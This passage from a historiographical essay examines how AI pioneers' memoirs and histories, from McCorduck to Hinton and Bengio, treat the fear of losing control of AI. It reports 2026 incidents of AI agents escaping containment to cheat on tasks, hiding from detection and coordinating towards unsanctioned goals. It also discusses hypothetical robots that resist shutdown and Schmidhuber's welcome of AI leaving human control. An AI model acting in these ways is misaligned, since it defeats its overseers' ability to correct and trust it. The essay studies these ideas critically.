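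There is little reason to doubt that Good meant what he wrote. Barrat quotes his own words, and Pendleton remembered his change of mind before she found the page. But both pieces of evidence come from Pendleton through Barrat, who was writing a book about how superintelligence could end the human era and was clearly thrilled that Good agreed with him. Another copy in the society's files would show whether the text is complete.

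The earlier historians did not leave out Good's change of heart to protect AI's reputation. McCorduck interviewed Good more than twenty years before he wrote the biography, and Crevier's book came out five years before it. Nilsson quoted the 1965 passage in 2009 without mentioning the change, but hardly anyone could have told him about it.

### What a silence can mean

If Pendleton had thrown the page away, Good would have been remembered as believing that the machine would save us. That loss would have been an accident, but a memoir may also omit the fear because its author never felt it, had no room for it, or didn't want to restart an old quarrel.

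From the chapter on his moral problems to the end of his memoir, Wiener does not discuss machines that act against their makers' wishes. He had already expressed this fear in 1950, when *The Human Use of Human Beings* warned that a machine able to learn need not make decisions people would accept. The memoir mentions that book only as a popular account of cybernetics "with the social elements underlined". Wiener also had space for the subject, since he included details as minor as the saffron sari he bought in Madras for his daughter. He may have left the fear out because a memoir recounts events, such as a refused request, a crossed-out name or a meeting with Reuther, and by 1955 no learning machine had escaped anyone's control.

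Simon wrote openly about his quarrels, so shyness is a poor explanation for anything missing from his account of his critics. He reprints a stern memorandum that he sent to the head of the psychology department in 1961, after a lunch at which, he says, "I did the shouting". He also repeats another guest's remark at a symposium that he had "the face of a fanatic". He had plenty of space, too. *Models of My Life* is 415 pages long and includes a conversation about labyrinths with the writer Jorge Luis Borges, a short story of Simon's own, and an account of falling in love with a woman who was not his wife. If an author this frank gave a danger little attention, he probably didn't think it was much of a danger, although the cut after Bellman's name shows that he did hold some things back.

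Other documents could show which of these explanations is right. The best evidence that an author had no such fear would be an interview or letter in which someone asked him about it directly and he dismissed the question. McCorduck's transcripts at Carnegie Mellon might contain such an exchange with Simon, Newell or Minsky. If an author ran out of room, a draft might include the missing passage, or he might have covered the subject more fully in something else he published around the same time. If he was avoiding a quarrel, his letters should show an argument that the memoir omits, probably along with other disputes with the same person.

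The documents also need to come from the right years. Good's paper appeared thirty-three years before his biography, and anyone who used the paper to infer his views in 1998 would have reached the opposite conclusion from the correct one.

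## The same chronicler later: McCorduck from 2004 to 2019

Pamela McCorduck returned to the danger of AI in 2004, 2015 and 2019, so her later writing helps to show whether authors who disagree about it have different evidence or just different temperaments. In 1979 she didn't know whether AI would succeed, which let her put the question of danger off. By the time of her memoir, a program had beaten the world's best Go players, and she needed another answer for worried readers.

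### The 2004 edition

For its twenty-fifth anniversary, McCorduck reprinted *Machines Who Think* with a new foreword, two timelines and a 30,000-word afterword on the years since. A review in the journal *AI & Society*, *Pamela McCorduck and A.K. Peters (eds): Machines who think* (2004), praised the courage it took to reprint such a book "without changes", but McCorduck had made one. She left out her quotations from Hubert Dreyfus's book, so the new edition gives readers less of a leading critic in his own words. She had asked Dreyfus for permission to reuse them, and he refused and told her he was seriously thinking of suing her for defamation.

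Some of the new material is light. The foreword begins with John McCarthy making an emergency landing in Alaska, and in the afterword McCorduck remembers AI in the early 1980s as a celebrity "stalked by paparazzi". But she also discussed the danger, and summarised her position in questions and answers on her web page for the edition.

By then the fear of losing control was hard to avoid. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, had warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might make humans an endangered species. Unlike Taube and Dreyfus, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was afraid that AI would work. He wanted research in AI and some other fields to stop.

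McCorduck replied that the dangerous scenarios were "entirely plausible" but that "the chance is worth taking". This answer is much clearer than anything in her summary of the 1979 chapters. Her examples of the benefits were robots that would help old people stay in their own homes and tiny sensors that looked for terrorists at the Super Bowl. Neither requires a machine cleverer than its makers, so someone could want both and still object to building such a machine.

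When asked whether machines would replace us, McCorduck listed three opinions. They might take over our ecological niche and wipe us out. They might make us cleverer, as the chess champion Garry Kasparov felt chess programs had done for him. Or they might relieve us of "the burden of managing the planet" and leave us to do what we do best, which she called "a rather pleasant prospect". People lose control in this third future as they do in the first, though to kinder machines. In 1977 she had been undecided about Asimov's version of it, but she now seemed to welcome it.

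McCorduck also doubted that anyone could say no to AI, because it continued the impulse that had given us libraries and encyclopedias. But people do sometimes resist old impulses. In the memoir she gave a better reason, which was that many countries do the research and any that gave it up would fall behind. Such competition makes the research hard to stop, but it doesn't make continuing any safer. I. J. Good had started from much the same premise about competition in 1998 and concluded that the machines would take over.

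### Perils, and a hundred-year study

In 2015 the website Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. McCorduck (2015) answered in *An Epochal Scientific, Technological, And Social—"Human"—Event* that people had developed a new mind likely to exceed ours in speed, breadth and depth. She wrote that no technology on this scale came without "disadvantages, even perils". But experts had already begun to deal with them through AI100, a Stanford-based study meant to run for a century. Eric Horvitz, a leading AI researcher at Microsoft, and his wife Mary paid for it.

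In 1973, McCarthy's optimism about technology was enough to delight McCorduck. Now she relied on a committee that included philosophers and lawyers as well as scientists, and she ended the essay with "We're trying. We could fail."

AI100 could offer only limited reassurance. According to the memoir, its first report came out in 2016 and covered eight areas of life, including transport, health care and jobs. The panel judged general intelligence to be very distant and saw no imminent threat to humankind. But it looked only as far as 2030, so even if it was right, its reassurance applied to just the next fourteen years or so.

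Horvitz had also organised a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar, California, in 2009. They thought an explosion of machine intelligence unlikely, but they still wanted better ways to understand and verify the range of things a complex system might do.

### The male gaze

By the mid-2010s, newspapers and bestsellers were carrying warnings about superior machines. McCorduck called the outburst a "pyrexia", or fever. In the memoir's chapter "The Male Gaze", she blamed it on the "profound, imminent threat" that AI posed to privileged white men. She told friends that these men had "always been the smartest one on the block" and felt threatened by something that might be smarter.

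The chapter takes its title from the film critic Laura Mulvey, who argued in 1975 that films usually tell their stories from a man's point of view and soothe male viewers by keeping the women passive. McCorduck found that she could replace "women" with "AI" in many of Mulvey's sentences. On this reading, men are comfortable with a machine as an object but want to prevent one that acts for itself, because it would threaten "male omnipotence, male control". McCorduck added that very few women had taken up the alarm in the same way.

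On the Lex Fridman Podcast she applied this to Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. If the machines did turn out to have agency, she said, "let's wait and see what happens". Perhaps people could give them ethics and empathy. If they turned out to be heartless, she joked, "we've had centuries of guys like that". But waiting is sensible only if people can still step in once they have seen what happens, and Musk and Hawking doubted that they could.

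McCorduck may well have been right about what some of them felt, but a person can hold a true belief for a bad reason. Joseph Weizenbaum may be an example, by her own account. In the 1970s she guessed that he had turned to moralising about AI because he couldn't do the science, and one of his colleagues confirmed this to her in confidence. Forty years later she wrote that he had proved "prophetic" about companies and governments using AI to track people.

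Her evidence that the fear is especially male is also weaker than it looks. She cites a New York University study in which women were only 18 per cent of the authors at leading AI conferences. If 820 men and 180 women wrote about AI, and one in ten of each were alarmed, 82 men and 18 women would be alarmed. Anyone reading their articles would think the fear was male, even though the men were no more likely to be alarmed than the women.

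The founders of AI are also a problem for her theory that privilege made men afraid of clever machines. Simon, Newell, Minsky and McCarthy had nearly always been the cleverest people in the room, so if she were right, they should have been especially afraid. Yet by her own account, they looked forward to machines smarter than people.

### The neutral machine that never came

The same chapter contains fears that McCorduck did accept, and several come from women. She quotes the software engineer Ellen Ullman, who said that "in some ways we've lost agency" once algorithms begin to create new algorithms and nobody can fully understand the result. Mary Shaw, a software expert at Carnegie Mellon, worried that driverless cars were moving too fast from assisting human drivers to replacing them. McCorduck asked who would get a warning when a system's learning took it in a harmful direction. She also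 quotes the Harvard computer scientist James Mickens, who called machine learning "inscrutable", and asks what happens when people connect something inscrutable to important things in real life.

These are fears about control, on a smaller scale than Musk's. They apply whenever people depend on machines they don't understand, even if the machines are no cleverer than people and don't want anything. Nilsson had called such dependence a "precarious position" ten years earlier.

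McCorduck wrote most frankly about bias, because it had disappointed a hope of her own. She had once blurted out to the painter Harold Cohen that part of AI's attraction was intelligence outside the male skull. She had grown up hearing that women mustn't be too clever, and a thinking machine would discredit that idea. Without quite admitting it to herself, she had also expected such a machine to be free of sexism and other bigotry, as if its reasoning came from a Platonic heaven.

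"How wrong I was", she wrote. She had overlooked that the people who write the programs and label the examples build in assumptions they have never examined, and that the programs then learn from thousands or millions of past human decisions. If a bank's loan officers used to turn down women they would have approved had they been men, a program that learns from their files will probably do the same, even if nobody at the bank intended it.

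The best defence of "The Male Gaze" starts from this mistake. McCorduck can say that she didn't have to prove a takeover impossible, because she was asking why a possible future disaster got the headlines when biased programs were already harming people with much less power than Musk. Her own hopes had kept her from seeing that harm for decades, so it is reasonable to suspect that powerful men's fears kept them from seeing it too. This is a strong argument for paying attention to dangers the famous alarmists missed, but it doesn't justify dismissing the ones they had found.

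Her mistake also helps the other side. The biased loan program picked up values its makers hadn't chosen and might not notice, which makes it a weak and ordinary case of Omohundro's problem of building in the right values. If people can't reliably keep prejudice out of a program that approves loans, they have less reason to be confident about the values of one that is cleverer than they are.

The Computer History Museum reprinted part of the chapter as McCorduck's *Panic and Privilege* (2020). The museum's introduction says that without fairness, safety and similar principles, AI "could indeed lead to the dystopian world decried by threatened white males", which allows that the men's fear could be justified even if they feel threatened.

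### Bostrom and the open letter

McCorduck does not explain every man's alarm as a psychological problem. In a later chapter, "Doing the Right Things", she calls *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, "a crackling study". Bostrom argues in the book that machines may reach or pass the human level around the middle of this century, and that learning to control them is the essential task of our age. "One of them, certainly", she replies, and lists saving the planet, democracy and economic equality as others. She agrees that a profound challenge lies ahead, but she disagrees that AI is unnatural or inhuman and adds that "complete control is a brittle illusion".

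That last remark is a significant concession. In her first chapter she complains that frightening scenarios are written as if humans had no agency, and insists that "we certainly do". Both can be true, since people may have some influence without full control. But then her disagreement with Bostrom is about how much influence is enough, a question she doesn't answer.

She was harsher about the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the risks of technology. It held a meeting in Puerto Rico in January 2015, and Musk gave $10 million for research. McCorduck contrasts the slow, steady AI100 with this "bright flash of male-gaze egos". Horvitz, her favourite source, didn't share that view. He had helped to organise the Puerto Rico meeting, and he told her that the two efforts had related but distinct goals and that AI100 was also interested in runaway AI. The alarmed people she names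 include an insider, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a textbook that she calls important. The open letter she criticises most, from the summer of 2015, called for a ban on autonomous weapons, which reflects a fear of misuse at least as much as a fear of machines taking over.

Horvitz also gave her a serious argument against delay. He said 40,000 patients a year were dying from preventable medical accidents and that AI could save many of them. Anyone who wants to stop AI research has to take those deaths into account. The argument is weaker against people who would keep the medical programs but not build a superhuman machine.

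The chapter opens with a question Simon had asked her forty years before, which was whether she would agree to "beasties" carrying on human values if they could do it flawlessly. He was surprised that she didn't say no at once. They never got as far as deciding what human values were, and beasties could carry them on "flawlessly" only if somebody had already solved the problem Bostrom was worried about.

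### From blasphemy to status

In the 1970s McCorduck had explained hostility to AI mainly by religion, through the Hebraic attitude. In 2019 she explained it mainly by gender and privilege, though both ideas had precedents in her earlier work. In *Machines Who Think* she had described a "Wicked Queen syndrome", after the queen in *Snow White*, in which people can't bear a rival for the title of smartest of them all. At a panel in Berkeley in May 1976 she had read out statements by nineteenth-century physicians and philosophers who were certain that women could never think, and compared them with a philosopher who might say the same of machines. The audience laughed, but Dreyfus, who was on the panel, was furious.

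The comparison worked better in 1976, when Dreyfus was denying an ability that machines might turn out to have, much as the physicians had denied one that women plainly had. The men of 2015 accepted that machines could have the ability and feared the consequences. McCorduck's comparison fits them only if machines are also like women in that men have no good reason to fear their independence. Film criticism can't show whether that is true of very intelligent machines, which is the point in dispute.

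McCorduck blamed much the same thing, a wounded sense of superiority, when people said machines would never outthink us and when people said they would. Simon's theory of hurt pride was also weak because it could explain opposite views in the same way.

The newer explanation does have advantages. Researchers could test it by asking men and women with similar knowledge how worried they are, whereas it is hard to see how a survey could detect the Second Commandment's influence on an atheist. It also suggests a response, bringing more kinds of people into the field. And it identifies control as what is at stake, where "Hebraic" had conflated control with blasphemy. McCorduck had come to separate the two herself. On the podcast she said that AI would have downsides but that "blasphemy is not one of them", and that people had "good reason to fear" such creations because they could get out of hand.

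In the memoir's last chapter, McCorduck returns to the old pair of attitudes and places the pioneers and herself on the Hellenic side. She calls both subjugation by the machines and the destruction of the human race "possible, if unlikely". Her view may be no calmer than in 2004, when her phrase was "entirely plausible", because a plausible event can be unlikely and she gave no numbers either time. In an interview about the memoir, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 20*, she said that she held both the hopeful and the fearful views, even though they were contradictory. She wrote that her greatest worry about AI was "what we aren't smart enough even to imagine".

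McCorduck ends the memoir with a speech from *Frankenstein*, a line of which had hung framed above her desk for years. The dying Victor Frankenstein urges a frightened crew to sail on through the Arctic ice because the danger makes the voyage glorious, but the captain turns the ship round. McCorduck took the speech as encouragement for a human race that, in her view, could not turn back from AI.

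## Memoirs and histories by the neural-network generation

McCorduck watched from outside as neural networks overtook her friends' methods. The researchers behind those networks were also starting to publish histories and memoirs. For decades most of the field had told them that neural networks would never work, and now journalists were asking them whether the technology would end the human race. They knew their readers had already heard that question, so they could not put it off as an author could in 1979.

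### Sejnowski and the naysayers

Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute in California, belonged to the small group that challenged logic-based AI in the 1980s. His book *The Deep Learning Revolution* explains how *deep learning*, the training of neural networks with many layers, went from "an arcane academic field" to a disruptive technology, according to Technica Curiosa's *Terry Sejnowski on the Future of Machine Learning* (2018). In *Why data is the new oil* (2018), a text adapted from the book, Sejnowski writes that computers can now recognise objects in images about as well as most adults, and that they learned to do so from experience, as animals did, without anyone telling them how to see.

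He treats the fear of losing control as other people's exaggeration. In The Verge's *A pioneering scientist explains ‘deep learning’* (2018), an interview about the book, he argues that the hype about killer AI, or about robots making us obsolete, ignores exciting possibilities. He thus answers the fears of losing control and of unemployment in the same way, by saying that AI will do a great deal of good. It may, but someone who fears a takeover can agree with that and still want to know what would prevent one.

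Sejnowski conceded more in his next book, *ChatGPT and the Future of AI*. In an excerpt titled *Could AI Achieve Superintelligence?*, he looks forward to personal tutors for everybody but also expects "a dark side", just as physics led to the atomic bomb. The bomb is an example of misuse, because its owner decides when it goes off. He then says that there have always been naysayers (a word Nilsson also uses for AI's critics) and advises readers to "move forward optimistically, expect surprises and prepare for unintended consequences", which is sensible if people can still correct the machines after a surprise.

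### LeCun on the wish to dominate

Yann LeCun published *Quand la machine apprend* ("When the Machine Learns") in 2019, when he was Facebook's chief AI scientist. Earlier that year he, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. His book combines a history of the field with an account of his own career and a long explanation of how machines learn. Like Nilsson, he leaves the large questions about the future until near the end.

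LeCun raises the fear himself, as an idea people have picked up from films. He thinks the film scenario confuses intelligence with the wish to dominate. He argues that people want power because they descend from social animals whose ancestors did better if they rose in the group. In his view, the wish doesn't grow with intelligence, as comparing the cleverest people with the most powerful ones shows. He has also pointed to orangutans, which are clever but mostly solitary and show little interest in ruling anyone. He concludes that because no machine has been through that evolution, a machine will want to dominate only if somebody builds the wish into it, which nobody has a good reason to do.

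This answer is better than Simon's or McCorduck's because it is about the machines, not the people who fear them. It is a good reply to Lewis Thomas, who was appalled at the thought of a machine with wishes of its own, but a weaker one to Omohundro, whose chess robot resists being switched off only because it can't win games once it is off.

Stuart Russell, the textbook author, took up this objection the same year in his book *Human Compatible*. His article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, based on one chapter of the book, is addressed to experts who dismiss the danger. A robot told to fetch coffee, his best-known example, has the same reason as the chess robot to stop people from switching it off.

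LeCun and Russell argued about this publicly on Facebook in the autumn of 2019. LeCun replied that only very incompetent engineers would give a powerful machine an objective without safeguards, and that engineers could add more whenever it behaved badly. Adding safeguards is like penalising the chess robot for defying its owners, which works only if the penalty is large enough. Engineers who set the penalty too low can raise it later, but only if they notice the mistake before the robot disables the switch.

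### Schmidhuber's cosmic ending

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who directs a research institute in Lugano, welcomes the prospect of losing control of AI, which frightens other people. His group developed LSTM, a network with a form of memory that phones later used to recognise speech. Near the start of his long *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, Schmidhuber (2022) acknowledges the objection that a participant shouldn't write the field's history. He is much quicker than Nilsson to credit his own laboratory.

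Schmidhuber's history of modern AI starts with the chain rule, a piece of calculus from 1676 that programmers still use to train neural networks. It includes no legends of golems or golden attendants, and it ends by placing AI in a history of the universe from the Big Bang onwards.

He claims that the most important events in that history fall into a simple pattern, which converges on a date he calls Omega, around the year 2040. As a formula, it is:

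time from event number *n* to Omega = 13.8 billion years ÷ 4<sup>n</sup>

The first division gives about 3.5 billion years, when life appeared. The sixth gives roughly 3.4 million years, when the first stone tools appeared, and the tenth gives 13,000 years, when farming began. The fourteenth gives about 1990, when the Cold War ended and the World Wide Web was invented. The fifteenth gives about 2030, when "many predict that cheap AIs will have a human brain power".

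Schmidhuber admits that he doesn't know why dividing by four works, that he also tried thirds and fifths, and that readers should take all this with a grain of salt. This caution is justified, because an author who chooses both the ratio and the events has plenty of freedom to find a pattern. The early events also provide almost no evidence for the date. The eleventh event, a population explosion in the Iron Age, came 3,300 years before 2040. Moving Omega to 2140 would lengthen that gap by only 3 per cent, and he allows errors of up to about 10 per cent. The last event in the series is itself a forecast, which leaves three events to support 2040: the first guns, the industrial revolution and the changes around 1990.

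His predictions for what follows Omega don't depend on the pattern. "Maybe it's just human-dominated history that will end", he writes. He expects AIs that invent their own goals to improve themselves quickly until they reach the limits of physics and computability. The Earth's thin layer of life receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy, so most AIs will leave for space, where the resources are. Their self-replicating factories will transform the solar system, then the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years, and eventually the rest of the reachable universe.

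Schmidhuber and Omohundro both expect advanced machines to seek resources. Omohundro concludes that they may take ours, while Schmidhuber thinks they will hardly bother. But the nearest materials and power stations for the first factories are on Earth, which is also part of the solar system that Schmidhuber expects the machines to transform. He adds that AIs that don't go where the resources are "won't have an impact", which means that the machines that expand most will shape the future, however gentle the others may be. If that holds in space, people on Earth can't rely on the average machine's lack of interest in them.

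He also offers the reassurance that a few of the machines will stay interested in living things until there is nothing left to learn about them, though a very clever machine might learn it all quickly.

Schmidhuber ends his history by speculating that machines will pass out of human control, and he doesn't treat this as a danger. In an essay for Scientific American's *Falling Walls* conference, he recalls deciding as a boy to build a self-improving AI that would become much smarter than he was. Then he could retire, and the AIs could solve the problems he couldn't and colonise the universe. This was the kind of machine that Good expected to start an intelligence explosion. Schmidhuber's 1987 diploma thesis was about programs that improve their own way of learning.

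In a talk transcribed in organism.earth's *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidhuber says that the near future will centre on people, but that in the long run "humans won't be able to follow". Kreye's interview with him has the same message in its title, *Human Beings Will Become Less Important*. Fredkin was similarly relaxed about people becoming pets, but Schmidhuber seems to expect that most machines will ignore people, as most city residents ignore birds.

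### Li's more earthly worries

Fei-Fei Li's *The Worlds I See* (2023) is the most conventional memoir of the group. Li moved from Chengdu to New Jersey at fifteen and helped with her parents' dry-cleaning shop while she studied physics at Princeton. She later led the creation of ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs. In 2012 a network built by Hinton and two of his students did so well in a contest based on ImageNet that much of the field soon changed its methods.

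*The Worlds I See* begins with Fei-Fei Li on her way to testify before Congress in 2018, so public worry about AI appears from the first chapter. But she gives most attention to the dangers of biased data, surveillance, military use, and the concentration of computing power in a few companies. She was a chief scientist at Google's cloud business when employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. She responded by helping to set up an institute at Stanford for "human-centred" AI, which brings in people from medicine, law and the humanities.

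These are mostly fears of misuse, and the institute is a reasonable response to them. Doctors and lawyers can point out what a hospital or a court shouldn't do with a machine, but it is less clear what they could do about a machine that prevented people from switching it off. Ethics had moved from the last chapter to the first, but the fear of losing control had not moved with it.

### Hinton's week in Stockholm

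In December 2024 Geoffrey Hinton went to Stockholm to collect a Nobel Prize in Physics, and within five days he gave an interview, a lecture and a short speech. Together they show that whether an author mentions a subject can depend a lot on the occasion.

The lecture, Hinton (2024), in *Boltzmann Machines*, is about a kind of neural network that he and Sejnowski worked on in the 1980s. Each unit in it is either on or off, and each connection between two units has a strength, or weight. The network learns in two phases. In the first, people show it real images, and whenever two connected units are on together, the weight between them goes up a little. In the second, the network produces images of its own, which Hinton compares to dreaming, and whenever two connected units are on together, the weight goes down a little. Over many rounds, then:

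change in a weight ∝ (how often both units are on with real images) − (how often both are on while dreaming)

Suppose, to invent some numbers, that two units are on together 30 per cent of the time with real images and 20 per cent of the time in dreams. The connection between them then gets stronger. If the two figures are equal, it doesn't change. The network's dreams gradually come to look like the images it has seen, without anyone choosing the individual weights.

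Hinton didn't mention danger in the lecture. He ended it by discussing whether the brain unlearns things during sleep, an idea about which he was "still optimistic". Two days later, in his *Banquet speech* (Hinton, 2024), he warned of surveillance, new viruses and weapons that choose their own victims. He also warned of a threat from beings more intelligent than ourselves, saying that "we have no idea whether we can stay in control" and that such beings "are no longer science fiction".

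Hinton left the danger out of his lecture because he was there to explain the physics, but anyone who had only the lecture would conclude that he wasn't worried. Similarly, if Nilsson's technical history leaves out a danger, that doesn't necessarily mean he was unworried about it.

Hinton gave his reasons in the interview, two days before the lecture. In *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he separates the risks of misuse, in which "people are still in charge", from the risk that the machines take over. He says leading researchers disagree about when machines will become more intelligent than people, but hardly at all about whether they will. The only good example he can find of something less intelligent controlling something more intelligent is a baby controlling its mother. He adds that it took a lot of evolution to produce that control, and that the two aren't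 far apart in intelligence anyway.

Hinton disagrees with people who say we will simply build the machines so that we can always control them. He argues that nobody builds them in that sense, because a programmer writes only the procedure by which a network learns, such as the rule for changing weights, and the rest of the network's structure comes from data. Training a network is therefore more like bringing up a child than writing a program, and what the child sees matters most. Companies train chatbots on nearly everything they can get, including the diaries of serial killers, which no sensible parent would use to teach a child to read.

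One could object to Hinton's example of the baby by pointing out that office managers often control cleverer employees. His generalisation probably holds best when the gap in intelligence is large, as between people and cattle, and he expects very large gaps. The comparison with a child is useful, but it can support reassurance as well as fear, since most children turn out reasonably well even though their parents can't inspect their brains.

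Hinton's argument also shows why it is no comfort to say that a computer does only what its programmer tells it, since these machines learn from experience. Sejnowski had admired them for the same ability. Although the two men invented the learning rule together and had the same knowledge of how these machines learn, Sejnowski became an optimist and Hinton an alarmist.

In the interview, Hinton gave a 50 per cent chance that AI smarter than us would arrive in four to nineteen years. A year earlier, he said, his range had been five to twenty years, so he had only subtracted the year that had passed. At a Toronto event reported in the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*, he guessed that the machines "will take over" and that humanity was "just a passing stage" in the evolution of intelligence. Yet in Stockholm he said that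 anyone who thinks a takeover is inevitable is crazy, and so is anyone who promises that all will be well. The two statements are compatible, because a best guess can fall well short of certainty. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* that in June 2026 Hinton was still saying the new beings would soon be much smarter than us.

The interviewer also asked Hinton what he would have done differently. He said he wished he had worried about the threat sooner, but he had "always thought superintelligence was a long way off". McCorduck remembered her friends saying much the same in the 1970s. Hinton now believes that assumption is why he didn't think about the problem, and says most people ignore a danger like this until it gets close.

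His own history suggests another reason. As a child of atheists at a Christian school, he learned to trust his judgment when everyone around him disagreed, and he says this kept him working on neural networks when nearly all computer scientists thought they were nonsense. He told the interviewer, "I'm very good at ignoring what other people say". The habit served him well for forty years, though some of the people he ignored may have been right.

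### What LeCun and Hinton disagree about

LeCun and Hinton both expect machines to become more intelligent than people, though LeCun thinks it will take longer. They also agree on how neural networks learn. They disagree about whether the people who build a very intelligent machine will decide what it wants. LeCun thinks they will, because a machine has no drives except those its designers give it. Hinton thinks they may not, because the designers supply only a way of learning, and the machine may pick up or work out aims that nobody chose.

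For a long time neither could point to much evidence, but by 2026 there was some. In September of that year, Bengio reviewed recent incidents involving AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* Some agents had escaped their containment to cheat on their tasks and had tried to avoid detection. Others had coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks. None of this needed an instinct to dominate, so LeCun may still be right about instincts. But he also concluded that machines wouldn't do such things unless somebody built the wish into them, and these agents did them without anyone having done so.

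In LeCun's defence, he has said for years that large language models, the programs behind these agents, are a poor design, and that future machines should plan their actions to satisfy objectives and safeguards that people have written. The incidents don't show that such a machine would misbehave, but they do show that companies will build and release another kind if it works well enough. His reassurance in 2019 assumed that engineers would be too sensible to do that.

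### From the last chapter to the letter of resignation

Hinton left Google in May 2023, when he was seventy-five. In Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he says that his age was part of the reason and that he had also changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with ours. Identical copies of a network can each learn something different and then share it by exchanging weights, whereas people have to explain things to one another in words. A later article in Noema gives a more dramatic account, in which an "epiphany" on seeing GPT-4 leads him to "defect" from the company and regret much of his life's work. It doesn't mention retirement. Hinton did change his mind, but we should expect later accounts to simplify how it happened.

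Younger researchers have since written accounts soon after the events they describe. On 11 September 2026, Joe Benton explained his resignation of two weeks earlier in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He expects that within a couple of years people may share the world with agents cleverer than anyone alive, whose aims differ from ours and whose abilities we can't effectively limit. "Humanity may not survive this transition", he writes. He was about to join METR, an independent organisation that tests how safe AI companies' systems are. He had meant to write a longer explanation later, but hurried because a colleague, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned too. Because he wrote so soon, hindsight had little time to alter his account of his motives.

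The fullest statement from a founder of deep learning is Bengio's (2026) open letter of 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, addressed to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He opens by admitting that for a long time he played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm, which he calls "motivated reasoning". He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that other people would find a way to prevent it. When ChatGPT came out, he saw that the field was much closer than he had assumed to systems that nobody knew how to control, and he decided to spend the rest of his career on reducing the danger.

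Simon and McCorduck had offered psychological explanations for other people's fear of AI, and Bengio offers one for his own earlier lack of fear. His is more believable because it is about his own mind and does him no credit. But like theirs, it isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous, since a person can be calm for a bad reason and still be right that there is nothing to fear. This kind of explanation would also be easy to overuse, because anyone could now say that McCarthy or Newell had been fooling himself too, and without documents from the time nobody could prove otherwise.

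In the rest of the letter he asks staff at the leading companies to consider leaving. He grants that they have good reasons to stay, mainly that they know far more than outsiders and have greater resources. But he thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it conflicts with releasing the next model. He also rejects the usual defences of the race, that the United States must win it before China does and that each company must win it because only that company would behave well. He thinks no country or company is ready to build such systems safely. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had used the first defence in 1983, with Japan in place of China.

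The obvious objection to Bengio's argument is that if everyone who cares about safety leaves, the people who remain will care less and the machines will be no safer. Whether this outweighs his argument depends on how much the safety staff can change from inside. Coxon, whom he quotes, described colleagues who had more or less accepted that the race would happen and concentrated on trying to make their own part safe. That suggests they changed little, but Coxon had just left, and people who resign are likely to have found the work less useful than those who stay do.

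Bengio also has an interest in the answer. He runs LawZero, a non-profit he founded in 2025 to build AI that follows human safety instructions and won't scheme against people. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. He says it lacks time "and people like you", so the letter is partly a job advertisement. He is open about this, and it doesn't make his reasoning worse, but a historian should keep in mind that he is a founder seeking support for his own organization.

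In the accounts of Hinton, Bengio and Benton, the fear has moved from the opening legends and closing forecast into the life story, where it explains why they resigned, issued a warning or changed their research. Sejnowski and LeCun treat it as other people's mistake, and the fears that shape Li's life story are mostly different ones. This is partly because memoirs are built around events. Wiener could write about refusing to share his missile research because the refusal had a date and consequences. A researcher who considered the danger in 2023 and went back to work has no such event to describe. Memoirs and open letters will therefore probably make it seem that more researchers have come to fear losing control than have.

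Histories of the field may be changing too. Christopher Summerfield, a neuroscientist and AI researcher, published *These Strange New Minds* in 2025. According to the publisher's page, the book begins with ideas from the seventeenth century, and its main questions include whether AI systems could deceive us and what they might make us do. These questions show what the publisher thinks readers want to know, and nobody was selling a history of AI with questions like these in 1979.

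Hinton's own book, *Smarter Than Us* (Hinton and Barss, 2027), is due on 26 January 2027. The publisher's description compares the arrival of superintelligent machines to the Copernican and Darwinian revolutions. Simon had used Galileo and Darwin to suggest that people feared AI out of hurt pride, whereas this description pairs the comparison with a warning that we can't expect such machines to remain subservient, so our survival depends on "ensuring they care about our wellbeing". The idea is the same as in Hinton's comparison of people and AI to a baby and its mother. It amounts to accepting that people will lose control and trying to make the machines that gain it kind, which somebody would still have to work out how to do.

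Three weeks later, *Deep Unlearning* (Gebru 2027) will come out. It is a memoir by Timnit Gebru, a former student of Li's who lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru has argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI companies are already harming. The same argument was the best one in McCorduck's "The Male Gaze".

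## What the pioneers said at the time, compared with what the histories kept

Bostrom (2014) writes in *Superintelligence* that most of the founders of AI never considered that their work might be dangerous. In his account, they expected machines to match human intelligence soon but failed to see that the machines would then surpass it, and they gave "no lip service—let alone serious thought" to safety. The histories can be blamed for leaving out the fear of losing control only if Bostrom is wrong and the founders did express it in their papers.

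An endnote to the passage names four exceptions: Wiener in 1960, Good in 1970, Minsky by 1984, and Fredkin in an interview that McCorduck describes in *Machines Who Think*, though her chapter summaries don't mention him. But there were earlier warnings. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog 2012), a timeline that Muehlhauser posted under his forum name, quotes Turing predicting in 1951 that machines would take control and Good describing the danger in 1959. Minsky raised the question of control in 1966, eighteen years before the date in the endnote.

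### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

In his earlier memoir, Wiener worried about machines that do what their owners want. His paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation," published in *Science* in May 1960, considers machines that follow their owners' instructions, which may not match what the owners want.

He first argued that a machine can do things its maker didn't foresee. Samuel's checkers program, for example, had learned to beat Samuel. Machines also work much faster than people, who may find out what one is doing too late to stop it.

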